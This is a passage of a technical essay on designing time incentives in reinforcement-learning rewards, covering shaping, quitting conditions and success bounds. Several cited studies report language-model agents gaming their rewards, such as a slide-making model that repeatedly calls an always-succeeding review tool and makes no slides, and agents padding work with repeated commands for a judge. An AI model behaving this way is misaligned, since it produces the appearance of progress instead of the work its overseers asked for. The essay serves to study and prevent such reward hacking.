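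Grabowsky and colleagues include the constant 3 to allow for slower driving when the situation calls for it. That part adds up to 450 for every completed drive, whatever its speed, so it doesn't reduce the reward lost by pausing. It does increase the reward lost in a crash, since a car that crashes halfway gives up 225 from this part alone. The study's experiments vary what the car perceives and keep the reward the same, so it is hard to judge from them how well the balance works. The listed inputs contain no step count, so the car can't observe how much reward a metre currently earns.

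A reward that shrinks over time isn't always meant to encourage speed. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2 and, as a match went on, scaled down every reward except the one for winning. Characters in the game grow stronger over time and collect rewards faster, so the scaling was meant to keep the size of the rewards comparable across a match. Without it, the late game would have dominated training.

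### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Progress bonuses have a well-studied relative in potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, such as the number of checkpoints behind the courier. On each step the agent receives, in addition to the ordinary reward, the discounted change in potential:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1}).$$

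Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Without a discount, an agent that passes through potentials 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 receives +1, +1, −1, +1 and +1, which adds up to 3, the difference between the last potential and the first. The detour backwards earned nothing. With a discount, the extra reward over an episode of $T$ steps adds up to

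$$\gamma^{\,T+1}\,\Phi(s_T) - \gamma\,\Phi(s_0).$$

The second term depends only on where the agent started, so no policy can affect it. The first term depends on where and when the episode ended, and it can change the best policy. Grześ drew attention to this in 2017 and showed that in tasks that end, the potential of every final state has to be zero. Otherwise a courier that runs out of time at checkpoint 19 keeps 19 points of extra reward, and one that gives up at checkpoint 5 keeps 5. With a final potential of zero, the step that delivers the parcel correctly carries a large negative number, which exactly cancels the extra reward the courier has accumulated.

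Discounting adds no net penalty for waiting here, because its two effects cancel. With a factor of 0.99, a courier that stands still at a potential of 10 receives −0.1 on each step. Each step of waiting also postpones the final deduction of 10, and the discount reduces that deduction by the same 0.1.

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the potential depends on the time step as well as the state, provided each difference uses the potential each state had when the agent was in it. The sum cancels as before. A designer can therefore let the shaping fade during an episode, but with a final potential of zero this gives the agent no new reason to finish early. If the designer instead sets the potential of a successful ending on step $T$ to $1 - 0.9\,T/100$, the first term remains and amounts to a decaying completion reward.

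Shaping that never changes the best policy cannot create a new preference for speed. If fast and slow success earn the same return before shaping, they earn the same return afterwards. Such shaping may help an agent learn a preference for speed that is already in the reward, for instance through a discount. A time incentive is meant to change what the agent chooses, so it changes the objective. Its designer can't rely on the guarantee that the best policy stays the same and has to argue that the time saved is worth what the agent gives up for it.

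With group-relative advantages, shaping may not help learning either. If an algorithm scores each attempt by its undiscounted total reward and every attempt in the group starts from the same state, potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero adds the same amount to each total. Subtracting the group's mean then removes that amount.

The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which a training run may never reach. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) trained agents on five MiniGrid maps with several exploration bonuses. One bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a state the agent has visited $N$ times, so it shrinks with repeated visits. They also tested each bonus in a converted form that is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

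The visit bonus helped on the hardest map, a large room with a locked door, where agents without a bonus never learned the task. Four of ten runs succeeded with the plain visit bonus and six of ten with the converted form. In the four-room maze, however, agents with either form earned less than agents without a bonus, though those with the plain form were only slightly behind. Agents trained with the plain form were still exploring inside rooms at the end of training, and on the map where Villalobos-Arias and colleagues inspected behaviour, agents with the converted form rarely went near the goal. The researchers also measured how differently two agents spread their time over a map, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). In the four-room maze, agents without a bonus differed by 0.62 from agents with the plain form and by 0.72 from agents with the converted form.

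Some of these differences were improvements, since the agents without a bonus had also missed the best routes on some maps. But the conversion did not reliably restore the behaviour agents would have learned without a bonus, at least in runs of this length.

### Rewards that lengthened episodes

The delay test assumes that the agent finds the best plan for its reward. Training doesn't always find that plan, but in several studies agents learned to keep acting instead of finishing the task.

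The clearest case is reward given by people. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied agents that a person trains by pressing one key for approval (+1) and another for disapproval (−1). In earlier experiments with Tetris and a driving task, 45 of 46 people gave more positive than negative reward in total. With such trainers, an agent can usually find a loop, such as walking in a circle, that earns more approval than disapproval each time round. Without a discount or a time limit, repeating the loop forever has an infinite return, so the agent does better by looping than by reaching the goal, however large the reward for reaching it.

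Knox and Stone tested this on mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. From the records of 19 trainers they built 19 models that predict the reward a trainer would give, and new agents learned from each model for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. By the end of training, agents with no discount never reached the top under any of the 19 models, and agents with a discount factor of 0.99 never reached it under 18 of them. Many agents performed well at first and then got worse at the task, but they still learned to collect reward. Under every model, agents collected more predicted reward with no discount than with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone watched agents from five of the models, and all five were driving in circuits.

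Knox and Stone propose discounting future reward much more heavily, and performance did improve as the discount factor fell. Heavier discounting helps because it shrinks the value of a repeated reward. A loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth about 50 with a discount factor of 0.99, 4.5 with 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.5, so at the lower factors a modest reward for reaching the goal is enough to beat it. But it also makes the agent less farsighted. At a discount factor of 0, the agent does whatever earns approval now and can't find a better route than the one its trainer has in mind. The trainers in this experiment had also taught agents that looked only at immediate reward, which probably affected how they gave reward. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in a grid world, where people trained agents that already used the discount factor under test. They conclude from both experiments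 that tasks with a goal need heavy discounting of human reward.

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) report a complete collapse with a far smaller bonus. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to research a topic and make slides with 14 tools, in episodes of up to 35 turns. The step reward was the change in the quality of the slides, plus 0.01 for an action that succeeded or minus 0.02 for one that failed, and 0.1 for finalising the deck. After 200 training steps, the model finished 95.8% of its test presentations. After 1,000 steps, it called a tool that reviews the deck on all 35 turns and made no slides. The review tool always reports success, so the model earned 0.01 per turn, or 0.35 in total, for an empty presentation.

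Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe the step reward as potential-based shaping. This is true of the change in quality, which adds up over the turns to the difference in quality between the final and initial slides, but not of the 0.01, which the model earns again on every turn.

Still, the bonus can't be the whole explanation, because by the same formula a typical deck from the model after 200 steps, with a quality score of 0.724 and about 22 turns, would earn roughly 1, far more than 0.35. The training code also gave −1 for a tool call that failed and −2 for output it couldn't parse, so a call that could never fail was attractive even without a bonus. The algorithm compared attempts in groups of two and rescaled the difference, so the better attempt got an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, even if their rewards differed by only 0.01. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam name three causes: the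 group size, the bonus, and the lack of a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

They avoided the problem by using the version from step 200. For future training, they propose a penalty on drift, larger groups, and either a penalty or diminishing returns for tools that only report information. Of the last two, only the tool penalty passes the delay test, but diminishing returns would limit the damage. If the 0.01 halved with each repeated review, 35 reviews would earn about 0.02 in total.

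Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, tested a stricter rule on agents that fix software. They rewarded the final outcome and each stage of the work, such as locating a fault or checking a repair. A language model judged some of the stages, and an agent can get a better rating from it with a show of effort, such as running the same test several times. They therefore added automatic checks on individual tool calls to detect repeated and empty commands. They penalized calls that failed a check but gave no reward for passing, so that the agent couldn't accumulate positive reward from the checks.

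To measure the effect of the tool-call penalty, Wang and colleagues repeated 30 steps of training without it. The agent solved 49.4% of the problems in a standard software benchmark, compared with 56.0% with the penalty, and made 18.7% more tool calls. Repeated commands rose 66.8% above the untrained model's level, whereas with the penalty they almost disappeared. The penalty removes one way of gaining from delay, but it doesn't reward speed, because a useful call isn't penalized however many calls came before it.

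Judges caused trouble less directly in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* by Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, using one score for the finished work and another from a language model that judged every turn. In one version, the turn score kept the same weight throughout training. In another, its weight fell to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates, so the decay ran over training, not within episodes.

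| Training | Average turns | Runs stopped by a limit | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score only | 45.1 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| With turn score, fixed weight | 82.4 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| With turn score, weight decayed to zero | 56.9 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the model kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before it delivered anything. After about 30 updates, the turn score was still rising while the outcome score fell. Decaying the weight removed most of the unfinished runs and gave the best overall result. Compared with using the outcome score alone, the gain came mainly from the longest of the four task types, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. The average on the other three rose from 0.559 to 0.568.

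Extra turns don't automatically earn more reward here, because Zhao and colleagues compare each turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn. A turn of average quality adds nothing, and a poor one counts against the model. Their tentative explanation is that the judge encouraged inspection and reflection, which helped early on, and that the model later overdid them. They chose when to start the decay after looking at the run with the fixed weight, and they report only one schedule. Some of the longer habits remained, since 6.2% of runs still hit a limit.

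Longer episodes aren't always a fault. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal and rewarded it once, at the end, with 1/20 for each automatic test its work passed. This reward encourages progress, since an idle turn earns nothing. But turns aren't penalized either, so an agent gains by continuing as long as it has some chance of passing another test. In their experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew out of control.

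*T1* tried several ways of shaping the reward by length. When a length penalty was added to the reward, the number of turns grew past 50 without levelling off, even though the penalty was meant to keep it down. *T1* offers no controlled comparison that would explain this. The main run, with a 122-billion-parameter model, switched length shaping off and only monitored the number of turns. The average rose from 10.4 to about 20.7 and then levelled off, while the share of test tasks solved rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

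Some of the extra turns were evidently useful, but not all. On six tasks that the finished model failed to solve, it spent between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, with more generous settings, used between 6 and 40. In another run, the turns rose from 22 to 30 for a reason unrelated to the reward: a fault in how the agent summarised its own history made it forget completed work and repeat it. A length penalty would have lowered the agent's reward for those turns without fixing the summaries.

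## When time pressure pays for giving up

A step penalty passes the delay test because waiting only adds to the agent's total penalty. But if the agent can end the episode without finishing the task, stopping at once may give the highest expected return, because every attempt incurs penalties and a failed attempt earns no reward to offset them.

### The quitting condition

Suppose success earns a reward $R$ and each step costs $c$. An attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and takes $n$ steps on average, counting failed attempts as well as successful ones. Let $B$ be the *do-nothing baseline*, the return of an agent that ends the episode at once without working on the task. Without a discount, the agent does better to quit when

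$$pR - cn < B.$$

The courier receives a reward of 1 for a delivery, pays a step cost of 0.01, has a limit of 100 steps and can choose an action that ends the trip. Ending it at once uses one step, so $B = -0.01$. If successful deliveries take 50 steps on average and failed trips run to the limit, the expected return from driving is $0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.70$ for a courier that delivers 20% of its parcels and $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.20$ for one that delivers 80%. Driving has a higher expected return than quitting only when the success rate is above 66%.

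This reward satisfies the intended ranking, since even the slowest delivery returns 0, slightly more than quitting. But a courier setting out doesn't know how its trip will end. Cutting the step cost to a tenth would lower the success rate at which the courier switches between quitting and attempting the delivery to about 9%.

The same calculation applies at every later step, using the remaining steps and the current chance of success and ignoring penalties already incurred. A courier robot with 40 steps left and a 10% chance of finding the address has an expected return of roughly $0.1 - 0.4 = -0.3$ from continuing. Its owner may well want it to stop, since searching for an address that doesn't exist only drains its battery. Quitting is a fault when the step penalty exaggerates the value of time, or when the agent is bad at the task only because its training has barely begun.

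*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate demonstrations, reduces the problem to three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. The best plan is to leave immediately if every step gives −1, and never to leave if every step gives +1. The two versions are meant to expose a common programming error that biases an agent towards ending episodes early or prolonging them. An agent with the first bias scores well on any task where leaving early is right, so *DERAIL* tests agents on both versions.

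A discount or a decaying completion reward doesn't give the agent a reason to quit if success is the only source of reward. Failing and quitting both return 0, so an attempt with any chance of success is worth making. This no longer holds when failed attempts earn partial credit.

### Quitting before learning the task

The quitting condition depends on how often the agent succeeds now, but the designer cares about how often it will succeed after training. An agent that starts quitting early in training may never improve, because it learns from its own attempts. Suppose a courier quits 99 trips out of 100, and its training algorithm compares groups of eight trips. About 92% of the groups then contain only quits and provide no learning signal. In the other groups, the one real attempt usually fails and scores far below the quits, so training makes real attempts even rarer.

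In the 60-cell corridor, a step penalty had the opposite effect and made agents explore more. Those agents could exit only by reaching the goal. If another exit is available, an agent will try it, and it soon looks better than the other actions.

Physical simulations often have an exit of this kind, because they end an episode when the simulated body leaves a desired region, for example by falling over. Ending episodes early usually speeds up training a great deal, according to *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), which plots how the total cost of controlling a pendulum changes with the controller's settings. But when each step has a cost, it also adds a local optimum where the controller drives the pendulum out of bounds, which avoids further costs. An algorithm that improves a policy by small changes can get stuck there, because all nearby settings are worse, even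 though a better one exists further away.

A game in which a wolf hunts sheep made this behaviour famous in China. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter issue that translates a Chinese press article, lists the rewards as +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for hitting a boulder and −0.1 for each second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. They had learned to run into the boulder, which killed them and stopped the time penalty. By the quitting condition, a wolf facing a 20-second chase loses less by going straight for the boulder if its chance of a catch is below 10%.

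One of the game's designers said that the main fault was too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep when trained for longer. That fits the idea that whether giving up earns more reward depends on the agent's skill, though longer training helps only if the agent still tries to catch sheep some of the time. The account comes from the designers through the press, without published data, so it is more useful as an example of the problem than as a measurement.

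### Keeping a guide until the agent is competent

In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) anticipated this kind of quitting and designed a reward to avoid it. They trained simulated robots to reach a given point in 3D scans of real buildings, using a depth camera and no map. A robot can end the episode at any time, but it succeeds only if it does so within 0.2 metres of the point. If the robot doesn't end the episode, it stops after 500 steps.

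The researchers wanted the robots to learn from a simple reward, 2.5 for success and −0.01 per step. They warned that an agent that can't yet reach the goal consistently would learn to end the episode immediately. The quitting condition supports the warning. If successful trips take 100 steps and failed ones run to the limit, trying is better than quitting only if the robot succeeds at least 77% of the time. A discount factor of 0.99 gives almost the same figure. Without a discount, even a guaranteed success is worth less than quitting if it takes more than 250 steps, so this reward also breaks the intended ranking for slow trips.

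To remedy this, they initially added a reward for progress, equal to the reduction in metres in the robot's walking distance to the goal on each step. With each step towards the goal at full speed, the robot earned 0.25 and lost 0.01, so it gained from moving long before it could complete a trip. The weight of this distance reward fell linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 80 million of 150 million training steps.

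Yokoyama and colleagues compared this schedule with one that kept the distance reward at full weight. They scored each successful trip as the fastest possible time divided by the time taken, and each failure as 0. For robots that could steer while moving and had six actions, fading the distance reward raised the success rate from 93.2% to 98.8% and the average time score from 82.2 to 88.9 out of 100. With 15 actions, success rose from 94.4% to 95.8% and the time score from 81.4 to 86.0. Results hardly changed for robots that had to stop to turn.

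Part of the gain in the time score comes from the extra successes, so the researchers also compared scores on only the episodes that every robot completed. The six-action robots still improved, from 90.4 to 93.7. The researchers attribute this to the distance reward favouring the shortest path, which isn't the fastest for a robot that can take a smooth curve. But something else, such as a discount, must contribute to this preference, because the undiscounted distance rewards of a successful trip add up to nearly the same total on any route.

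Robots trained with the guide kept attempting the task after the guide had gone, because by then they succeeded often enough for an attempt to be worth making. Yokoyama and colleagues didn't report a run with the simple reward from the start, so the study doesn't show that fading prevented quitting. The researchers also drove a real robot around an apartment, where the steering version averaged 48 seconds per trip and the stop-and-turn version 74. Both versions had trained with the fading reward, so this comparison is between ways of moving, not between rewards.

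### A coding agent that stopped after one turn

The most complete collapse covered here began with an attempt to fix the opposite problem. In *EvoTrainer*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, manage the training of others. It examined the results of each run and proposed the next change, and people approved the runs. One of the trained models, with 4 billion parameters, repaired bugs in software projects by searching, editing and testing over many turns, and hidden tests then checked the repair.

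In one run, the average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76 between training steps 75 and 125. The share of tasks solved also rose, from 29.7% to 33.3%, so the problem wasn't visible from the score alone. By step 125, 61% of attempts took more than 70 turns, and the number that the system's filters flagged as degenerate had risen from 23 to 194.

Chen and colleagues multiplied the correctness score by an efficiency factor, 1 − 0.3 × (turns used / turn limit). They tried this with two versions of the score, one that rises in jumps and one that is continuous. A control run used the continuous score without the factor.

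| Reward | Training step | Tasks solved | Average turns | Average correctness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase score with factor | 0 | 21.3% | 36.7 | 0.537 |
| | 50 | 18.0% | 7.3 | 0.572 |
| | 150 | 0.0% | 1.0 | 0.495 |
| Continuous score with factor | 0 | 24.7% | 36.5 | 0.834 |
| | 50 | 19.2% | 6.2 | 0.892 |
| | 150 | 0.5% | 1.2 | 0.911 |
| Continuous score, no factor | 0 | 23.5% | 36.8 | 0.821 |
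| | 50 | 27.1% | 41.2 | 0.798 |
| | 150 | 29.5% | 44.2 | 0.860 |

With the factor, both models cut their turns by about four fifths in the first 50 training steps and then stopped working on the tasks. By step 175, the continuous version averaged one turn and solved no tasks. The control still solved 26.5% of its tasks at step 350, averaging 39 turns. Each row group is a single training run, and the control run is a control only for the continuous version, because no run used the staircase score without the factor.

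Chen and colleagues blame the factor for the collapse but don't show how it made stopping attractive. Their tables suggest an explanation, though it is an inference that no experiment has tested. A model that does nothing can still get a high correctness score. At step 175, the continuous version solved no tasks and took one turn per attempt, yet it scored 0.91. A plausible reason is that most of a project's tests already pass before the bug is fixed. These scores appear to leave the factor out, since the two continuous runs start with almost the same score although only one has the factor.

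The factor barely reduces the reward for an idle attempt of one turn, which earns about 0.91. A full solution scores 1 before the factor is applied, and its reward falls to 0.91 if it uses 30% of the turn limit, so any slower solution earns less than doing nothing. The paper doesn't state the turn limit. If it was 100, the threshold would be 30 turns, and the model averaged 36.5 at the start of training. A solution of that length would have earned less than doing nothing under any limit below about 120.

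The staircase score fails in a different way. Idle attempts earned about 0.49 on average, while a full solution earns at least 0.70 even on the last permitted turn, so this version keeps the intended ranking. But the model solved only about a fifth of its tasks, and its attempts averaged 0.54 overall. With a limit of 100 turns, the factor takes 11% off the score for an attempt of average length, which reduces 0.54 to 0.48, just below what idle attempts earned. This meets the quitting condition again, except that failure earns partial credit instead of the usual zero.

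This arithmetic doesn't explain the whole collapse. After 50 steps, the model with the staircase score averaged 0.57 in about seven turns, or 0.56 after the factor if the limit was 100. Dropping to one turn per attempt then lowered its average reward. It may have done so because of how the algorithm compares attempts. When all attempts at a task fail with the same score, they differ only in the number of turns, and the shortest gets a full-sized advantage however small the difference, as happened with the slide-making model. Such groups would have become more common as the model solved fewer tasks. By step 150, the attempts at each task all earned practically the same reward, so the model had no signal that could have led it back to working on the tasks, and it was still taking one turn per attempt at step 250.

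The credit for idleness does not explain the collapse by itself either. The control model kept working, even though it could have earned about 0.91 by doing nothing and averaged only 0.86 to 0.89 from step 100 onwards. The factor seems to have pushed the models towards shorter attempts, and the partial credit meant that they lost little by shortening them all the way to one turn. The reward that Chen and colleagues eventually adopted for software tasks has no penalty for turns, and adds small bonuses for searching before editing and for testing after an edit.

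### Making an attempt worth more than quitting

We can compare the usual remedies using the courier that delivers 20% of its parcels. Its successful trips still take 50 steps on average, and its failed trips 100.

| Reward | Return of an attempt | Return of quitting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Step cost of 0.01 | −0.70 | −0.01 |
| Step cost, minus the do-nothing baseline | −0.69 | 0 |
| Step cost in successful episodes only | 0.10 | 0 |
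| Step cost, with every failure returning −1.01 | −0.71 | −1.01 |
| No step cost until the courier is competent | 0.20 | 0 |

*Success gating* means applying the time bonus or penalty only in successful episodes, as in the third row. A failed trip then carries no penalty, so the courier has no reason to avoid an attempt, but it also has less reason to avoid failure. Suppose failed trips again run to the limit. With the ordinary step cost, the long route, which succeeds 98% of the time, returns 0.62 on average, and the short route, which succeeds 85% of the time, returns 0.53. With gating, the long route returns 0.64 and the short route 0.68, so the courier now prefers the short route even though it loses more parcels.

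Gating can also backfire when failures earn partial credit. If the coding agent's factor applied only to solved tasks, an idle attempt would keep its 0.91, while a solution that used half the turn limit would earn 0.85. To prevent this, the designer has to add the speed incentive to the reward for success instead of deducting it. For example, a solved task could earn 1 plus 0.3 times the unused fraction of the turn limit. Even the slowest solution would then earn 1, more than the idle attempt's 0.91.

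There are few direct experiments on gating, but in *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a gate on a related reward. They trained a language model to judge which of two long answers is better, using search tools to check facts. The model earned a reward for a correct judgment and a smaller one for choosing suitable tools. It received the tool reward only if its judgment was correct. When Hu and colleagues removed that condition, the model searched far too much, both in training and in later tests. They call this reward hacking and suggest that the model was collecting tool rewards even when its judgments were wrong.

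Without any tool reward, the model avoided searching, wrote shorter responses and judged less accurately. Doubling the weight of the tool reward while keeping the gate did not significantly change accuracy, so in this case the gate mattered more than the exact weight. The result supports gating in general, but it doesn't show how well gating works for speed, because this reward encouraged tool use and a time incentive usually discourages it.

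Subtracting the do-nothing baseline deals with credit that an idle agent receives for free. The designer runs the scorer on the untouched task, which gives a score $S_0$, and rescales the agent's score $S$ to

$$\frac{S - S_0}{1 - S_0}.$$

With $S_0 = 0.91$, an idle attempt gets 0, a full solution gets 1, and a partial repair that scores 0.95 gets 0.44. Applying an efficiency factor to these values can no longer make an idle attempt worth more than a solution.

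The order of the two operations matters. If the designer applies the factor first and then subtracts a fixed baseline for the task, every attempt in a group loses the same amount, so the group-relative advantages don't change. If the designer subtracts first, an agent that breaks working code can end up with a negative score, and the factor, like a discount, then makes a slow failure earn more than a quick one. The designer can avoid this by setting negative scores to 0, but then a harmful edit is treated no worse than no edit. Subtracting the baseline doesn't counter a step cost, because it changes the return of attempting and of quitting by the same amount, as the second row of the courier's table shows.

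Another remedy is to make every failure at least as expensive as the longest failed attempt. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) does this for an agent that decides when to call a simulator while it searches for a solution that reaches a target value. Each call costs 1. With no other reward, the agent could get the highest possible return, 0, by never calling the simulator and never reaching the target. The paper therefore adds a final penalty to episodes that fail. If the limit is $L$ calls and the agent has made $l$ of them, the penalty is

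$$-(L - l) - 1.$$

With a limit of 50, an episode that fails after 10 calls returns $-10 - 41 = -51$, and one that fails after 50 calls returns $-50 - 1 = -51$. The slowest success returns −50. Giving up early therefore returns no more than failing late, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

The penalty has to be large enough to have this effect. If the extra penalty for quitting at once were 0.5, the courier's return would be −0.51, still higher than the −0.70 from an attempt. But a full-size penalty leaves the agent no reason to save calls in an episode that is bound to fail, because each further call subtracts 1 from the return and reduces the final penalty by 1. A designer who wants hopeless attempts to end early has to accept some incentive to quit.

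*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* mentions a penalty for ending the episode and an "alive bonus", a positive reward for each step the episode continues. For the courier, a bonus of 0.01 would cancel the per-step penalty, and a larger one would fail the delay test.

The designer can also leave out the time incentive until the agent is competent. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that, in language models, strong penalties on tool calls early in training may discourage exploration and teach the model to avoid tools altogether. The quitting condition gives a rough idea of how long to wait. For the courier, the step cost is safe to add once the success rate is well above 66%.

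That figure has to hold for each kind of task the agent can recognise, not just on average. Suppose four fifths of the courier's parcels go to town addresses, where it succeeds 95% of the time, and the rest go to farms, where it succeeds 30% of the time. Its overall success rate is 82%. But if trips to both places take as long as before, a farm trip still returns −0.55, so once the step cost applies, the courier gains by refusing every farm parcel. Waiting until the agent is competent before rewarding speed also can't fix a reward that breaks the intended ranking. Under the coding agent's continuous score, a model that solved every task would still have earned more by doing nothing whenever the solution needed more than about 30% of the turn limit.

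## Setting the strength: how much success is traded for speed

Once trying earns more than quitting, the strength of the time incentive determines how careful the agent will be. The courier robot's short route takes 20 steps and succeeds 85% of the time, and its long route takes 35 steps and succeeds 98% of the time. Under the maze reward of the Farama Foundation, with a limit of 100 steps, the expected returns are

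$$\text{short: } 0.85 \times 0.82 = 0.697, \qquad \text{long: } 0.98 \times 0.685 = 0.671 .$$

A robot that maximises its return therefore takes the short route and loses 15 parcels in 100 instead of 2.

If we replace the 0.9 in the formula with a coefficient $a$, the returns become $0.85\,(1 - 0.20a)$ for the short route and $0.98\,(1 - 0.35a)$ for the long one. They are equal when $a = 0.13/0.173 \approx 0.75$, and the long route is better below that value. If the designer uses only a discount factor $\gamma$, the routes tie when $\gamma^{15} = 0.85/0.98$, or $\gamma \approx 0.9906$, and the long route is better above that value. The common default of 0.99 is slightly lower, so it favors the short route.

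| Reward | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze reward, limit of 100 | 0.697 | 0.671 | Short |
| Coefficient of 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.740 | Long |
| Limit of 200 instead of 100 | 0.774 | 0.826 | Long |
| −1 for a lost parcel instead of 0 | 0.547 | 0.651 | Long |
| Discount factor of 0.99 alone | 0.695 | 0.689 | Short |
| Discount factor of 0.995 alone | 0.769 | 0.822 | Long |

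As the third row shows, raising the time limit can also change which route is better. A limit of 120 steps is already enough.

A discount factor lets the designer read the trade-off directly. Each extra step reduces the return by a fraction $1 - \gamma$, so the agent will give up to that fraction of its successes to save one step. A café willing to lose one delivery in a hundred to save a single step would use a factor of 0.99. A hospital willing to lose one in a thousand to save ten steps would use about 0.9999. The maze reward has no such fixed rate, because a step removes a larger share of the remaining reward late in the trip.

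### How long to keep working

Many agents choose how long to work before they hand in a result. A language model can check its answer once more, for example, or a robot can take another measurement. Suppose that an agent can't tell whether its work is already good enough, and that the chance of success after $T$ steps of work is $1 - e^{-kT}$. A large $k$ means a quick task. If the reward for success decays as $e^{-\lambda T}$, the expected return from stopping at $T$ is

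$$V(T) = \left(1 - e^{-kT}\right) e^{-\lambda T}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $k e^{-kT} = \lambda\,(1 - e^{-kT})$. The left side is the success rate gained by working slightly longer, and the right side is what the decay takes from the success rate already achieved. Solving for $T$ gives the best stopping time and the success rate at that point:

$$T^* = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{k}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \text{success} = \frac{k}{k + \lambda}.$$

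With $\lambda = 0.01$, which is almost exactly equivalent to a discount factor of 0.99, an agent on a quick task ($k = 0.1$) stops after 24 steps with a success rate of 91%. On a slow task ($k = 0.02$), it works longer but succeeds less often, stopping after 55 steps with a success rate of 67%.

| Time incentive | Quick task ($k = 0.1$) | Slow task ($k = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate of 0.01 | Stops at step 24, 91% success | Stops at step 55, 67% success |
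| Step cost of 0.01 | Stops at step 23, 90% success | Stops at step 35, 50% success |
| Decay rate of $k/10$ | Stops at step 24, 91% success | Stops at step 120, 91% success |

A step cost $c$ reduces success more on slow tasks. The best achievable success rate is $1 - c/k$, so at $c = 0.01$ the agent doesn't attempt a task with $k$ below 0.01. The last row shows that a decay rate proportional to the task's speed has the same effect on both tasks. This supports measuring an attempt's cost against a budget for the task, as Ye and colleagues do in their tool-use method.

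The formula applies only when the agent doesn't know whether it has succeeded. If the agent can see a test pass, it should continue until the test passes and then stop, because a failed attempt earns nothing under a decaying completion reward. Giving agents a reliable way to check their work therefore removes much of the conflict between speed and success.

### A limit on lost success

A designer who doesn't know $k$, or the routes the agent will find, can still limit the damage. Suppose every failure earns 0, a success earns at most 1, and the time incentive removes at most a share $\varepsilon$ of that, so that the slowest success earns at least $1 - \varepsilon$. For any policy $\pi$ with success rate $p(\pi)$, the expected return $G(\pi)$ then satisfies

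$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,p(\pi) \;\le\; G(\pi) \;\le\; p(\pi).$$

Let $A$ be the policy with the highest return and $B$ the policy with the highest success rate. Then

$$p(A) \;\ge\; G(A) \;\ge\; G(B) \;\ge\; (1 - \varepsilon)\,p(B).$$

The best policy under the reward therefore has a success rate of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ times the best achievable rate. If the best achievable rate is 98% and the time incentive removes at most 5% of the reward, that policy succeeds at least 93% of the time.

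The maze reward removes up to 90%, so a policy that maximizes it is guaranteed only a tenth of the best success rate. This bound is nearly tight. A policy that always succeeds on step 100 returns 0.10, while one that succeeds on the first step 11% of the time and otherwise fails returns 0.109. The bound is conservative for less extreme choices. It rules out the courier's short route only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.13, but the calculation above puts the switch at 0.75.

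*GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) gives a version of this bound for planning problems. Its criterion adds a fixed bonus $K$ for reaching the goal to a term that falls as the cost rises but stays within a fixed range. An agent can prefer the less successful of two policies only if the lower success rate divided by the higher is above $K/(K + \text{range})$. To guarantee that a policy with 90% success beats one with 89%, $K$ has to be more than 89 times the range. In the terms used here, speed can then account for at most about 1.1% of the reward for success.

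A penalty for failure tightens the limit on how much success can be traded for speed. If a failure earns $-F$ instead of 0, adding $F$ to every outcome brings failure back to 0 and doesn't change how policies rank. The time incentive then removes at most $\varepsilon/(1+F)$ of the reward for success. With a penalty of 1, the maze reward guarantees at least 55% of the best success rate, instead of 10%.

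With a limit of $L$ steps, a discount factor $\gamma$ removes at most a fraction $1 - \gamma^{L}$ of the reward for success. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 100$, this is 63%. Keeping the loss within 5% at the same limit requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.9995. Without a step limit, a slow enough success is worth almost nothing, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Crispino, Freire and Delgado (2024) state in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* that only two of the known rules for trading success against cost can guarantee a chosen share of the best success rate in every problem. In their example, a traveller at home at 11 a.m. has to reach the airport by 11 p.m. The probability of success is 0.999 if the traveller leaves at once, 0.998 if they leave two hours later, and 0 if they do nothing. A rule set to guarantee at least 0.998 of the best success rate allows either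 departure time but rules out doing nothing.

The proof uses the assumption that failures earn nothing. If they can earn partial credit of up to $f$, the return of policy $A$ can be as high as $p(A) + (1 - p(A))f$, and the guarantee weakens to

$$p(A) \;\ge\; \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)\,p(B) - f}{1 - f}.$$

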